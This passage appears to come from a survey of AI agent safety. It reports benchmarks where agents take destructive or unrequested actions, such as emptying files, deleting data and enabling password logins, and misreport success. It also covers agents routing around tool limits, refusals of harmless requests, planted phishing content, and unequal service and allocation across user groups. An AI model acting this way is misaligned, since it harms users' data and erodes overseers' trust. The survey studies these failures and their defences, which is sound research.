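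*VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often cause harm while completing a task. Four strong agents completed 95% of its 150 small programming tasks, but only 37% without causing harm. In one task, the user wants a script that adds the contents of one file to another and can run twice without adding them twice. The agent met that condition by emptying the first file. Tests that checked only the result would have passed it.

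Three more benchmarks test agents that operate a desktop computer. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) presents BLIND-ACT, a set of 90 tasks. Some look harmless until the agent considers the context, some are ambiguous, and others are contradictory or impossible. In one ambiguous task, the user asks the agent to run "a script" that organises files, but the folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without reading it, and that script deleted everything. The two smallest models carried out the fewest harmful plans, but mainly because they were not capable enough to finish them.

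Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, automated the search for ordinary requests that lead agents to cause harm. Their system, AutoElicit, takes a task that an agent completes safely and changes the wording slightly, up to ten times, adjusting it based on what the agent does. Other models check that each version still sounds like a normal, harmless request. One such change led an agent to allow password logins for a whole machine while it was setting up a restricted account. The researchers count only harm that the agent worked towards because it misunderstood what the user wanted, so they exclude slips such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". They also tried 117 checked wordings on seven other agents. Depending on the agent, 35% to 54% of the wordings led to harm in at least one of three attempts.

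An agent carrying out a harmless request can also encounter content that someone has planted, and then the failure is no longer clearly an accident. This is common in OS-BLIND, the set of 300 tasks in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026). In 159 of them, the user gives the agent an ordinary task and the agent runs into a phishing page, a deceptive pop-up, or illegal or risky content. The phishing pages and pop-ups are attacks on the agent or its user. The remaining tasks include true accidents, such as forwarding a document that contains passwords, but also setup scripts that contain malicious code. Claude Opus 4.5 did harm in 55% of the 159 tasks and 40% of the rest.

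| Benchmark | Systems | Result | Planted harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnderSpecBench | Claude Haiku 4.5, Codex-5.1-mini and DeepSeek-v4 in three coding tools | Overstepped in 27–46% of runs | No |
| OverEager-Bench | Six models in Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI and OpenHands | Overstepped in 0.2–27.7% of runs | In scenarios about obeying injected text |
| VeriHarm-Bench | GPT-5.6-Sol, GPT-5.5-Pro, Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 | Finished the task and did harm in 58% of tasks | No |
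| BLIND-ACT | Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 | Pursued a harmful course in 81% of tasks and completed it in 41% | In some tasks, such as a file of threats the agent is to post |
| AutoElicit | Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Operator | Harm from 58–87% of starting points | No |
| OS-BLIND | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, six open models and several multi-agent systems | 48% for Opus, 73% for Sonnet, over 90% for most others | In more than half the tasks |

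These results can't be ranked against each other, and none measures how often agents do harm in ordinary work. BLIND-ACT uses tasks that were refined until they reliably provoked failures. AutoElicit is designed to search for failures. Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which a weaker agent had already done harm, though their result does show that stronger models also do harm on many of those tasks.

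### Why injection defences don't help

Spotlighting, a defence against prompt injection, marks outside text so that the model can distinguish it from the user's request. The rebuilt Replit case has no injected instruction for such a defence to catch. The user sincerely wants the search repaired, the project's notes are true, and running the tests is good practice. Even a perfect filter for injected instructions would let all of this through, and the tests would still wipe the records.

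The transcripts show agents failing to connect facts. Wang and colleagues used a judge model to review 164 harmful sessions of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64, the agent had already read something that revealed the hazard, such as a list of files with a size of zero, but it never named the hazard before acting.

General safety instructions do little better. Ding and colleagues took 50 tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 had always failed and told the agents to identify and refuse harmful actions. Opus still failed on half of them, and a smaller open model, EvoCUA-8B, failed on all of them. A monitor called MirrorGuard cut EvoCUA-8B's failures to 24%, but in another test the version built on that model refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks. Almost all refusals by the Claude models came at the first step, so these models rarely refused when a hazard appeared later, after they had accepted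 the task.

### Comparing the remedies

Wang and colleagues ran about half of their replications again with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' repairs. These runs include attacks as well as accidents. Added together for the five models, the results were:

| Defence | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 26 of 198 |
| Limits in the tools, such as restricted credentials and spending caps | 26 of 730 |
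| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 |

Confirmation looks perfect here partly because the simulated user approved only actions that the task called for. Real users are less attentive. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that people approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Even a careful user may be no safer if the prompt hides the danger. Lemkin might well have approved "Run the tests?" because it sounds harmless. The drop in GPT-5.6-luna's completed tasks suggested that confirmation makes agents finish fewer tasks, but this is less certain because the other four models finished a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without any defence. However, the two sets of tasks were not the same.

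Narrow permissions work even when nobody is paying attention. If the agent working on Replit's test copy had held no credentials for the live database, its command would have failed. Grigorev drew this lesson from his own accident, and argues in Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that limiting access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command. Wang and colleagues' results give him some support. When they wrote variants that achieved a blocked result by another route, the limits in the tools failed in 98 of 352 sessions, mostly because a check recognised only one form of the action. Even without an attacker to design such a variant, an agent that meets an obstacle may find another route by itself. However, some jobs need broad permissions. An agent assigned to delete old records, for example, must be able to delete records.

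For those jobs, the remaining protection is to make the action reversible, for example by moving files to a holding area before erasing them, and to keep backups that the agent can't reach. PocketOS kept its backups on the same volume as the database, and DataTalks.Club's snapshots belonged to the infrastructure that the agent destroyed, so in both cases the agent could reach both the data and the copies. Someone also has to know that the backup works, which Lemkin didn't when the agent told him it wouldn't. Restoring can also affect more than the lost data. According to Replit's documentation, which The Stack quotes, a rollback affects the entire development environment, including later edits and database changes. Backups also can't reverse a payment or undo the publication of a screenshot.

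A warning that names the hazard reaches the agent earlier, before it chooses what to do. Wang and colleagues tested such warnings on the replications each model repeated most often, where it did harm in 85% to 98% of sessions. They added a note after each tool output and varied only its content. With a neutral note of the same length, the harm rate was 83% to 98%. A note that gave the relevant fact lowered it to between 58% and 82%. When the note gave both the fact and its consequence, for instance that the tests drop the production database, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did harm in only 1 of 40 sessions, and no other model did so in more than 62%. Repeating the rule in the user's message left the harm rate at 67% to 80%.

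Somebody must know about a hazard to write a warning for it, and an engineer who knows that the tests wipe live data should disconnect the tests from that data instead. Warnings are more useful for hazards that software can recognise in general, such as a command whose path leads to a production server or an empty file. They also work better on some models than on others. In 22 of 49 harmful sessions with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the model took the harmful step even with the hazard spelled out immediately before it.

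Users can also help prevent these actions. In Qu and colleagues' paired test of 76 scenarios, telling the agent what it was allowed to touch cut overstepping in Claude Code from 17.1% to 0.0% with the model GLM-4.6 and from 15.8% to 3.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But the effect with GLM-4.6 shrank to 2.6 percentage points in the larger benchmark, where other features of the scenarios also varied. Naming the exact target is probably the better habit, given how badly agents guess. It also helps if the program around the model has a built-in way to ask the user questions. In Ji and colleagues' tests, Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's own tool and in 10.5% inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped without asking.

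### Could a person have done the same?

Many engineers would call these incidents operator error. People deleted production databases long before agents existed. An engineer at the software company GitLab did so in 2017, and Ji and colleagues based some of their tasks on that accident. Grigorev, who had overruled the agent's advice, takes responsibility for his loss. Press reports blamed an outage at Amazon on its coding agent Kiro, which they said had deleted and recreated an environment, but Amazon said the cause was misconfigured access controls. On this view, headlines about AI distract from badly set up systems in which a human would eventually have caused similar damage.

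Much of the evidence supports this. The hazard explains nearly all the harm in the replications, the situation matters more than the model, and restricted credentials and separate backups were good advice before AI agents existed. A company that blames a deletion only on the model, and waits for a better one, leaves the hazard in place.

But agents' mistakes are distributed differently from people's. GPT-5.6-luna deleted the files behind the iCloud placeholders in 28 of 30 repeated sessions. If a thousand human assistants were given the same folder, some would notice that the copies were empty, and those who didn't would seldom repeat the mistake. Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake in many households until the vendor changes the model. People who cause an accident also usually know soon afterwards what they did, while an agent may report success in its closing message.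 And a person who has heard "change nothing" twenty times will at least hesitate before running a command that involves the database, but Wang and colleagues found that repeating a rule had little effect on the agents.

None of these studies gave the same tasks to people, so it is unknown whether a competent engineer, new to the project and in a hurry to fix the search, would have run the Replit tests less than half the time.

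## Unequal quality of service across users

An agent that never deletes the wrong thing can still fail some users more often than others. For example, a shop's telephone agent may handle returns well for most callers but keep mishearing the names of callers with unfamiliar accents.

### What counts as quality-of-service harm

A system causes quality-of-service harm when it works worse for some groups of users than for others. Bryan and colleagues give this as their example of a safety failure. Microsoft's announcement of the taxonomy describes it as serving users differently "without explicit instructions to do so". Because nobody attacks the system or orders the difference, it is a safety failure under the working definition whenever users lose something through the worse service, such as an afternoon spent on the phone or a refund they never get.

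The taxonomy takes its idea of responsible AI from Microsoft's older rules for its product teams, the Responsible AI Standard. Version 2 (Microsoft, 2022) requires a similar quality of service for "identified demographic groups, including marginalized groups". The rule covers differences that Microsoft can remedy by building the system differently. Teams must list the groups at risk (including combinations, such as older women), test the system on each, set limits before release, and tell customers about any gap that remains above the limit.

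The standard has separate goals for allocation harm, in which a system unfairly gives some people less of something scarce, such as jobs or loans, and for output that stereotypes, demeans or erases a group. A recruitment agent could cause both of these harms as well as unequal quality of service. If it often misunderstands questions from applicants who write in their second language, they get worse service. If it then ranks them lower for the job, that is allocation harm. If it jokes about their grammar, the output demeans them even if every answer was correct.

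Deliberate discrimination is misuse, because someone intends certain users to get worse service. Suppose a landlord tells a letting agent's software to answer applicants with foreign names last. Those applicants may wait as long as they would with an unintentionally biased system, but better training data would not help them, because the software is doing what the landlord asked.

Researchers measured gaps in service long before AI agents existed. *Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Two years later, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found that speech recognition from five large companies got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Those systems are long out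 of date, but newer studies still rely on the same method of reporting results by group.

### Where the differences come from

A model learns most about the kinds of language that are common in its training data. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research that found African American Language in as few as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major data sets, partly because automatic filters for quality and toxicity had removed it. Later training can make this worse. In another study the paper cites, the models that grade answers during training tended to give higher scores to mainstream English.

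The way a person writes also affects the answer they get. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real requests that Chinese speakers had made to chatbots and had a model translate each into English at several levels of fluency. They gave 5,000 of these versions to 34 open models. Misspellings in the request did not carry over into the answers, but weak organisation and poor vocabulary did. Each step up a four-point fluency scale raised the quality of the answer by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of five, depending on the aspect of fluency, so going from the bottom of the scale to the top on one aspect would add about 0.1 to 0.4 points.

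The effect is small, though a learner is often weak in several aspects at once. It is also a problem for people who use a chatbot to make up for poor English, because the letter it drafts will share some of the faults of the request. The study used imitations of learners' English rather than their actual writing. One aspect, the development of ideas, also partly measures how much a request tells the model, and a person would give a worse answer to a vague request too.

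*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks (2025)* tested models on the same multiple-choice questions in several English dialects. Among questions the models had answered correctly in standard English, accuracy in other dialects was up to 16 points lower on one test and 20 points lower on another, with Singaporean and African American English among the worst affected. These figures exaggerate the gap because they leave out questions the models got right only in dialect. The drop across all questions was smaller.

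Models also respond to what they know or guess about a user. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users (2024)* tested this by putting a short biography of the user before each question. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 gave less accurate answers to users described as less educated or less fluent in English, and Claude withheld information from less educated users more often. The researchers suspect that the models picked up a common human prejudice from people who rated answers during training. All three models are now more than two years old, but a current agent can make such guesses without a biography because it may have the user's name, e-mail and months of stored conversations.

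Safety filters can also refuse harmless requests from or about certain groups. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff (2026)* describes a user who wrote "Judaism is my heritage and my identity" and was refused by Llama-3-8B on the ground that a reply might seem discriminatory. Differences between groups were often larger in smaller models than in leading ones. Haq and Saldías found that two open models refused more often when users said they were Black, but not when only their dialect suggested it. Comparing refusals across groups can mislead, because some groups appear more often in a test set's hostile prompts, many of which a model should refuse.

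### Agents in many languages

Until recently, nearly all tests of agents were in English. For *BabelArena*, Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) translated 699 tasks, such as ordering food and planning a trip, into 22 other languages, along with most of the databases and tool descriptions the agents needed. The five models they tested had success rates 5.7 to 9.5 percentage points lower in languages with little training text, such as Khmer, Lao and Tamil, than in well-supported languages such as English, Chinese and Spanish. Claude Opus 4.8's rate, for example, fell from 51.3% to 44.8%.

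The researchers also had a model label 1,600 failures in four languages. In Thai and Tamil, a larger share of the failures came from agents misusing tools or looping without making progress. In Tamil, some agents filled in a tool's fields in the wrong language. Such an agent might chat fluently with its user and still fail to place an order, so testing only its conversation would miss the problem.

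*OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents in English and ten other languages on a simulated phone with e-mail, a calendar and other apps. With three attempts at each task, every agent had a lower success rate outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points.

Some of that gap comes from flaws in the test. For example, one English task asked for events whose titles begin with "Research", but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" as job titles. For Claude Opus 4.7, the Meta team attributed 55% of the gap to the agent, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to the automatic scoring. Five annotators checked 140 of these judgements and agreed with 91% of them.

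The three agents studied most closely spent more of their effort looking things up and less making changes when they worked in languages other than English. They handled numbers and categories about as well as they did in English. The extra failures came mostly from taking too many or too few actions and from poor final replies. In Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian, some of the most serious errors occurred because the request lacked cues that English gives through articles and plurals. An agent that can't tell whether a user means one meeting or several might cancel all of them, so worse service can also mean more destructive mistakes.

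How well an agent works in another language depends on which parts of the task are in that language. Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026), in *SEATauBench*, tested customer-service agents in five languages used in Southeast Asia, changing one layer at a time. Average success was 62% when everything was in English, 61% when only the conversation was in the local language, 55% when only the tool descriptions were, and 51% when the whole task was, with Thai lowest at 45%. The test of tool descriptions used only two of the three models, so the results aren't exactly comparable. Still, a company that tests its agent by chatting in Thai over an English database will probably overestimate how well it works for a business that keeps its records in Thai.

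*MAPS (2025)*, an earlier benchmark in eleven languages besides English, found that agents' performance fell by up to 16% on one set of tasks and their vulnerability to attack rose by up to 27% on another. People who use an agent in a poorly supported language may therefore face more accidents and more successful attacks.

### Dialects and accents

The best evidence about dialect comes from a study of real people, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026). Participants each tried to complete four tasks, such as returning an order, by typing to a shop's agent. The agent, which ran on the 2024 model GPT-4o, succeeded in 50.6% of tasks for white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap remained after the researchers allowed for age, education and experience with AI. It was widest among people aged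 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 people.

The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details, such as the wrong item, for the second group (39.0% of tasks, against 25.2%). The researchers read 45 failed conversations and put the main blame on the user in 62% of them and on the agent in 24%. But the users' errors included ambiguous requests and instructions they had only partly followed. A company can't choose customers who phrase everything the way its agent expects, and a good shop assistant clears up many such errors by asking.

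Developers usually test agents with a second model that plays the customer, which is much cheaper than recruiting people. Seshadri and colleagues chose tasks on which the agent succeeded with simulated customers 50% of the time on average. Its success rate was almost the same with speakers of Standard American English, but 11 points lower with the other group. The simulated customers were also about twice as likely as real people to say things like "please" and "thank you".

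Speech adds another source of error. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, tested three companies' voice systems on 114 shop tasks, first with American accents and then with a variety of accents:

| Voice system | American accents | Varied accents | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 45% | 44% | 1 point |
| OpenAI | 71% | 60% | 11 points |
| xAI | 48% | 30% | 18 points |

The voices were synthetic, so the researchers treat the result as indicative, but the variation between companies suggests that a large loss isn't inevitable. In the conversations the team reviewed, the main obstacle was verifying the customer's identity. The agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and they couldn't do anything else without those details.

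Good average accuracy in speech recognition can hide this kind of failure, because a few words matter far more than the rest. *Voice Agents (2026)*, a survey, describes the same problem in clinics, where recognition can look acceptable overall but get many of the critical words wrong when speakers switch between languages.

### How agents widen a gap

If errors are independent and nobody repairs them, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a twenty-step task about 82% of the time. At 97% per step, it completes the task only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54). Few users would notice a two-point difference in a chatbot, but at each step of this task it lowers the completion rate by about 27 points.

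An agent that fixes its own errors can shrink the gap considerably. If each step succeeds with probability p and the agent notices and fixes a share r of its errors, the effective chance of success per step is 1 − (1 − p)(1 − r). If the agent fixes 80% of errors for everyone, the two groups finish 96% and 89% of their tasks, a gap of 7 points. If it fixes 80% for the first group but only 40% for the second, the second group finishes about 70% of its tasks, and the gap is back to nearly 27 points.

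Agents may correct their mistakes less reliably for some users than for others, because they often need the user's help to do it. An agent that mishears a name because of the speaker's accent may also mishear the correction, as happened when callers in Ray and colleagues' study spelled their names.

Trying again doesn't reliably help either. For most of the agents in Caciolai and colleagues' study, extra attempts didn't close the gap because the same tasks failed every time. Claude Opus 4.7 was an exception. Its gap between English and the other languages fell from 14.0 points on a single attempt to 9.1 points when one success in three was enough, but rose to 17.5 points when all three attempts had to succeed. A patient user can therefore recover some of the loss by spending time that an English speaker doesn't have to spend, but retrying doesn't solve the problem for a business that needs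 the agent to work every day.

Real errors are not independent. If an agent mishears callers with a certain accent only when they give a name, the gap in service arises once and does not grow with the length of the task, unless the agent saves the misheard name to its memory.

Systems with several agents can make errors that a single chatbot wouldn't. Many pass messages between agents in English whatever language the user speaks. In *Translating the Translator*, Agrawal and Feng (2026) had one agent extract information from a text and another answer a question about it, with 300 questions in each of four languages. When the agents exchanged messages in English and the answer was translated back, accuracy was 13.0 points lower in Spanish and 30.6 points lower in Hindi than when they kept to the user's language. The study used one fairly small model and counted only exact matches, so a correct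 answer in slightly different words was marked wrong, which probably inflates the loss. Developers can avoid this loss by letting the agents work in the user's language.

Models process text in fragments called tokens, and some languages also require more of them. For the same tasks, Kuang and colleagues' agents read 1.69 to 2.06 times as many tokens in the least supported languages as in English, with about the same number of turns. A long task may then exceed what the model can take in at once. In Caciolai and colleagues' tests of open models, this initially cut short up to 20% of runs in Chinese, 34% in Japanese and 44% in Hindi, and the team had to rescore those runs with a larger limit. A program would also condense a Hindi user's conversation sooner, and condensing is how the OpenClaw assistant lost its instruction.

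### Measuring the gap

The agent in the earlier example completes 90% of tasks for native English speakers and 80% for everyone else. If nine out of ten users are native speakers, its average is 89%, which doesn't show the gap between the groups. Disaggregated evaluation means reporting the result for each group separately.

Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time for one group of users and 80% of the time for another. The difference is 10 percentage points. The ratio of the success rates is 0.89, which makes the gap look small, but the second group experiences failures twice as often. The worst-group score is 80%, however much better the first group does. Microsoft's standard lets a team set either an absolute or a relative limit on the gap, and that choice can determine whether the gap seems to be growing.

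Caciolai and colleagues tested four versions of the Qwen 3.5 model and concluded that the gap between English and other languages doesn't close as models get larger. Their averages imply that the weakest version solved about 18% of tasks in English and 10% in the other languages, while the strongest solved about 32% and 19%. The difference grew from 8.1 to 12.7 percentage points. But the ratio of the other languages' success rate to the English rate improved slightly, from about 0.55 to 0.60, and the strongest version solved nearly twice as many tasks in the other languages as the weakest. Because the gap widened by one measure and narrowed by the other, a report should give the success rates themselves and not just one measure of the gap.

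Testers also need enough users. To find a difference between success rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of users in each group is:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of detecting a gap when none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap (80% power). For success rates of 90% and 85%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 users per group, each doing one task. For 90% and 80%, about 200 per group are enough.

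Few studies of real users are nearly that large. Seshadri and colleagues also compared young adults in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria and found no significant differences between countries. The agent's success rate was 49.2% for the American speakers of the standard dialect and 43.5% for the Kenyans. By the same formula, a test would need about 1,200 conversations per group to detect a real gap of that size reliably. They had about 160, so their result doesn't show that the agent served the two countries equally well.

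Testing combined groups requires many more users. Five languages, three age bands and two sexes make 30 groups, which at 680 users each would take more than 20,000 users. Among 30 small groups, one also tends to score badly by chance, so a tester should retest the worst group with new users before drawing conclusions. *Voice Agents* notes that the studies it covers contain limited evidence on combined groups and on how gaps change over time. Testers can save some effort by giving every group the same tasks, as the language benchmarks do, because differences in task difficulty then cancel out.

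A company can see a user's language in its logs, but usually not the user's race, education or disability, and it may have good reasons not to ask. To compare quality of service across those characteristics, it has to recruit volunteers who agree to share them.

### Which differences are unfair

Measured service quality can differ between users without anyone being treated unfairly, because some users pay more, some make harder requests, and some want to be treated differently.

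Microsoft's phrase about explicit instructions excludes the case of a company that gives paying customers a stronger model, since the company chose the difference and customers can read about it before they pay. Whether essential services should have a paid tier is a fair question, but it concerns the company's prices, not a failure of the agent. A paid tier can still conceal a quality-of-service harm that nobody chose. If a plan allows a fixed number of input tokens a month, a Tamil speaker who uses about twice as many tokens per task gets about half as much done for the same money.

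Success rates can differ between groups even when an agent serves them equally well, because some groups ask for harder tasks. Suppose an agent completes 95% of easy tasks and 70% of hard ones for everybody. A group that asks for hard tasks a fifth of the time will see 90% success, and a group that asks for them half the time will see 82.5%. Comparing the groups on the same tasks removes the gap. But some tasks are hard only because of how someone built the system. A clerk who speaks both Thai and English would find a return no harder to handle in Thai, so an agent that fails more often in Thai is still providing unequal service.

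Microsoft's standard allows teams to record "justifiable factors" for a remaining gap, such as background noise in speech recognition, which makes speech harder for anyone to follow. In Ray and colleagues' tests, however, noise lowered the three systems' scores by only 2 to 4 points, so it could not explain a loss of 18 points from accents. It is harder to decide whether noise justifies a gap when one group calls from noisy places more often, perhaps because its members share small flats or work outdoors. A company that knows about this can design for it, for instance by offering to continue in writing.

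An adaptation that the user asked for isn't a harm. Less detail is better service for someone who wants short answers in plain words, but the same answer would be worse service if the agent had guessed from a name that the user couldn't cope with more. *HALF (2025)* includes a test for such guesses, in which a model chooses one of five explanations of a topic, from simple to complex, for a learner. The model is told only the learner's sex and whether they are Western, Arab or Asian. The test covers 928 topics, and the learning goal is the same for everyone. If the model regularly picks simpler explanations for one group, it is making an adaptation that nobody requested. An agent with a memory could keep acting on such a guess for months, so users need a way to see and correct it.

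The clearest cases of unfairness are therefore gaps in quality that depend on the user's group rather than the request, that users neither chose nor want, and that the maker could reduce at a reasonable cost. How much they matter depends on the stakes. A slightly worse birthday poem does little harm, but a voice agent that can't recognise a patient's name may keep the patient from renewing a prescription. People will disagree about what cost is reasonable, particularly for a language with few speakers. Caciolai and colleagues found that larger models didn't narrow the difference, which is a reason not to just wait for the next model.

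### Levelling down

A company can also close a gap by making the service worse for the users it serves best. Suppose its rules require at least 75% success for every group and a gap of no more than 5 points, and its agent succeeds 90% of the time for one group and 80% for another. It can meet both limits by raising the second group to 85% or by lowering the first to 85%, which helps nobody. Microsoft asks teams in its standard to reduce differences and warns that this "may appear to affect system performance", but the standard's two limits would not by themselves rule out lowering the better-served group's results.

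A shop that wants to protect callers with varied accents could unintentionally serve them worse by choosing the voice system with the smallest accent gap. In Ray and colleagues' tests, Google's system had the smallest gap, at 1 point. OpenAI's had a gap of 11 points but completed 60% of tasks for callers with varied accents, compared with 44% for Google's.

Judging systems by their worst group avoids this mistake, because lowering the best score can't raise the worst. But a company could improve its service for the majority year after year, leave everyone else at 80%, and keep the same score. A sensible rule would use the worst-group score to choose between systems, report the gap between groups next to it, and require a reason for any change that makes a group's service worse.

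There is a reasonable case for levelling down. If voice login locks out many people with certain accents, a bank might switch it off for everybody until it works for them too. Most customers would lose a convenience, but as long as voice login works for most customers, the bank has little reason to fix it quickly or to keep enough staff on the telephone line that the others need. The case is stronger when users compete for something scarce, such as the last appointment of the day, because an agent that works better for one patient then leaves less for the next.

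## Unequal allocation when agents decide between people

A booking agent may understand two patients equally well but have only one appointment left that day. If it chooses between them unfairly, it causes allocation harm. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) lists jobs, credit, housing, healthcare and education among the things people can lose this way.

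An agent with one user seldom has to choose between people, and most models learn from conversations that have only one user. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that an agent with several users has to find the permitted action *a* with the largest weighted sum w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + …, where Uᵢ(a) is how well the action serves user i and wᵢ is that user's priority. In this formula, somebody outside the model sets the priorities. If nobody does, the agent still acts in a way that favours some users over others.

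### One meeting, three offices

One agent in the taxonomy by Bryan and colleagues manages calendars across the world and favours American staff. An invented example shows what such an agent has to decide. Suppose a company has ten people in Seattle, four in London and three in Singapore, and all 17 must attend a one-hour meeting every week. In winter, London is eight hours ahead of Seattle, and Singapore is eight hours ahead of London. Everyone works from 9:00 to 17:00, and a meeting's inconvenience to one person is the number of hours it starts before 9:00 or ends after 17:00. A meeting that starts at 4:00 has an inconvenience of five hours, and one that ends at 21:00 has an inconvenience of four.

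| Rule | Seattle (10 people) | London (4) | Singapore (3) | Total per meeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise the total | 9:00, no cost | 17:00, 1 hour each | 1:00, 8 hours each | 28 hours |
| Minimise the worst share | 12:00, no cost | 20:00, 4 hours each | 4:00, 5 hours each | 31 hours |
| Rotate the burden | 3 hours each on average | 3 hours each on average | 3 hours each on average | 51 hours on average |

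The schedule with the smallest total, 4 × 1 + 3 × 8 = 28 hours, puts the whole night shift on Singapore because that office has the fewest people. An agent with no bias against Asia would therefore produce the result Microsoft describes just by minimizing total hours.

Every slot gives somebody a share of at least five hours. In several slots the largest share is exactly five, and the table shows the one with the lowest total. Rotation holds the meeting at noon in each city in turn, so everybody has one easy week, one late evening and one very early morning. This is the most equal result, but its total is nearly twice the smallest one because ten people in Seattle now take their turn at the late and early meetings.

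How the company measures inconvenience matters as much as which rule it uses. If a meeting at 1:00 is much more than eight times as bad as staying an hour late, the company might square the hours before adding them. Noon in Seattle then gives the smallest total, and it is also the slot that minimises the worst share.

Economists call the first two rules utilitarian and egalitarian. *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation* (2026) treats them as two ends of one scale. A company sorts people from worst off to best off, gives each position a weight, and adds up the weighted benefits. Equal weights produce the utilitarian rule, and putting all the weight on the worst-off person produces the egalitarian one. The company can also choose weights in between.

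### When nobody states the rule

Microsoft's calendar agent has no rule of this kind, so the outcome depends on the model's own tendencies. Yang and colleagues warn that a model may favour assertive wording or people in the roles that message it most often. In the invented company, most messages would come from Seattle.

These tendencies can stay hidden until the agent has to choose between people. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) had five models play a professor who receives e-mails asking for a paywalled article, an unpublished data set or a CV. When only one person asked, every model agreed, whatever the person's country. They then made the models choose between two people, one from the Global North and one from the Global South, using 2,560 pairs of countries in both orders. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to choose the person from the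 South, while two small open models, Gemma 3n and Llama 3.1 8B, tended to choose the one from the North.

The large models chose mostly by national income, favoring the researcher from the poorer country, and showed little or no preference when the two countries were equally rich. Many professors might approve of this, but a professor who delegated the e-mails would not know that the agent was doing it, and switching to a cheaper model could reverse the preference. A tester who sent one request at a time would have found no preference.

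*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested how 20 models share out work. Each model assigned tasks, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of differing ability. The researchers gave it the return on cost so far and the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same share and approaches 1 when one recipient has everything. They scored fairness as 1 minus the Gini coefficient. The models scored between 0.415 and 0.637, compared with 0.817 for assigning tasks at random.

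Shi and colleagues conclude that most models are utilitarian, meaning that they accept inequality for the sake of output, but the study's figures suggest that the inequality came from poor judgement. GPT-5-High, the least equal model, produced a lot of inequality for very little extra output. It earned a return of 44 in the study's units, while a simple rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest earned 39 with a fairness score of 0.959. A rule that favoured the recipients with the best returns earned 122. One reason for GPT-5-High's low return is that models such as GPT-5 relied heavily on ability ratings they saw at the start, even after the results contradicted them.

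Instructions that promised rewards for equal shares, or threatened penalties for unequal ones, raised fairness somewhat, by an average of 0.08 in the ten models retested. Most of these models still divided the work less equally than random assignment would have. The simulation shows that a capable model can divide work less equally than a one-line rule, although no person lost anything in it and the models date from 2025.

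### Ranking job applicants

Hiring has the most evidence, because researchers can borrow the swap test from studies of human employers. The tester changes only a detail that should not matter, such as a name, and compares the two decisions. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of invented applicants for real American job advertisements. The applicants in each pair had the same education and work history, but one had a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively Black one. For each applicant, the model had to answer yes or no to a telephone interview.

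GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, accepted only the White-sounding applicant in 953 of 24,024 pairs and only the Black-sounding applicant in 443, a gap of 2.1 percentage points. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black-sounding names by 0.4 to 3.0 points and four had no clear gap. Two of the nine gaps could be chance, given how many models the team tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men over women by 1.9 points, while ten of the twelve later models with results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

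The average gap can be small even when many decisions depend on the applicant's name. Llama 3.1 8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs (15% of the total), but most of these differences cancelled out, leaving a gap of 3.0 points. A model with no gap at all could still reject thousands of people it would have accepted under another name.

The direction of the bias can also depend on the question. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. They asked five models to estimate a salary for each version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 1.0% to 2.8% higher for men.

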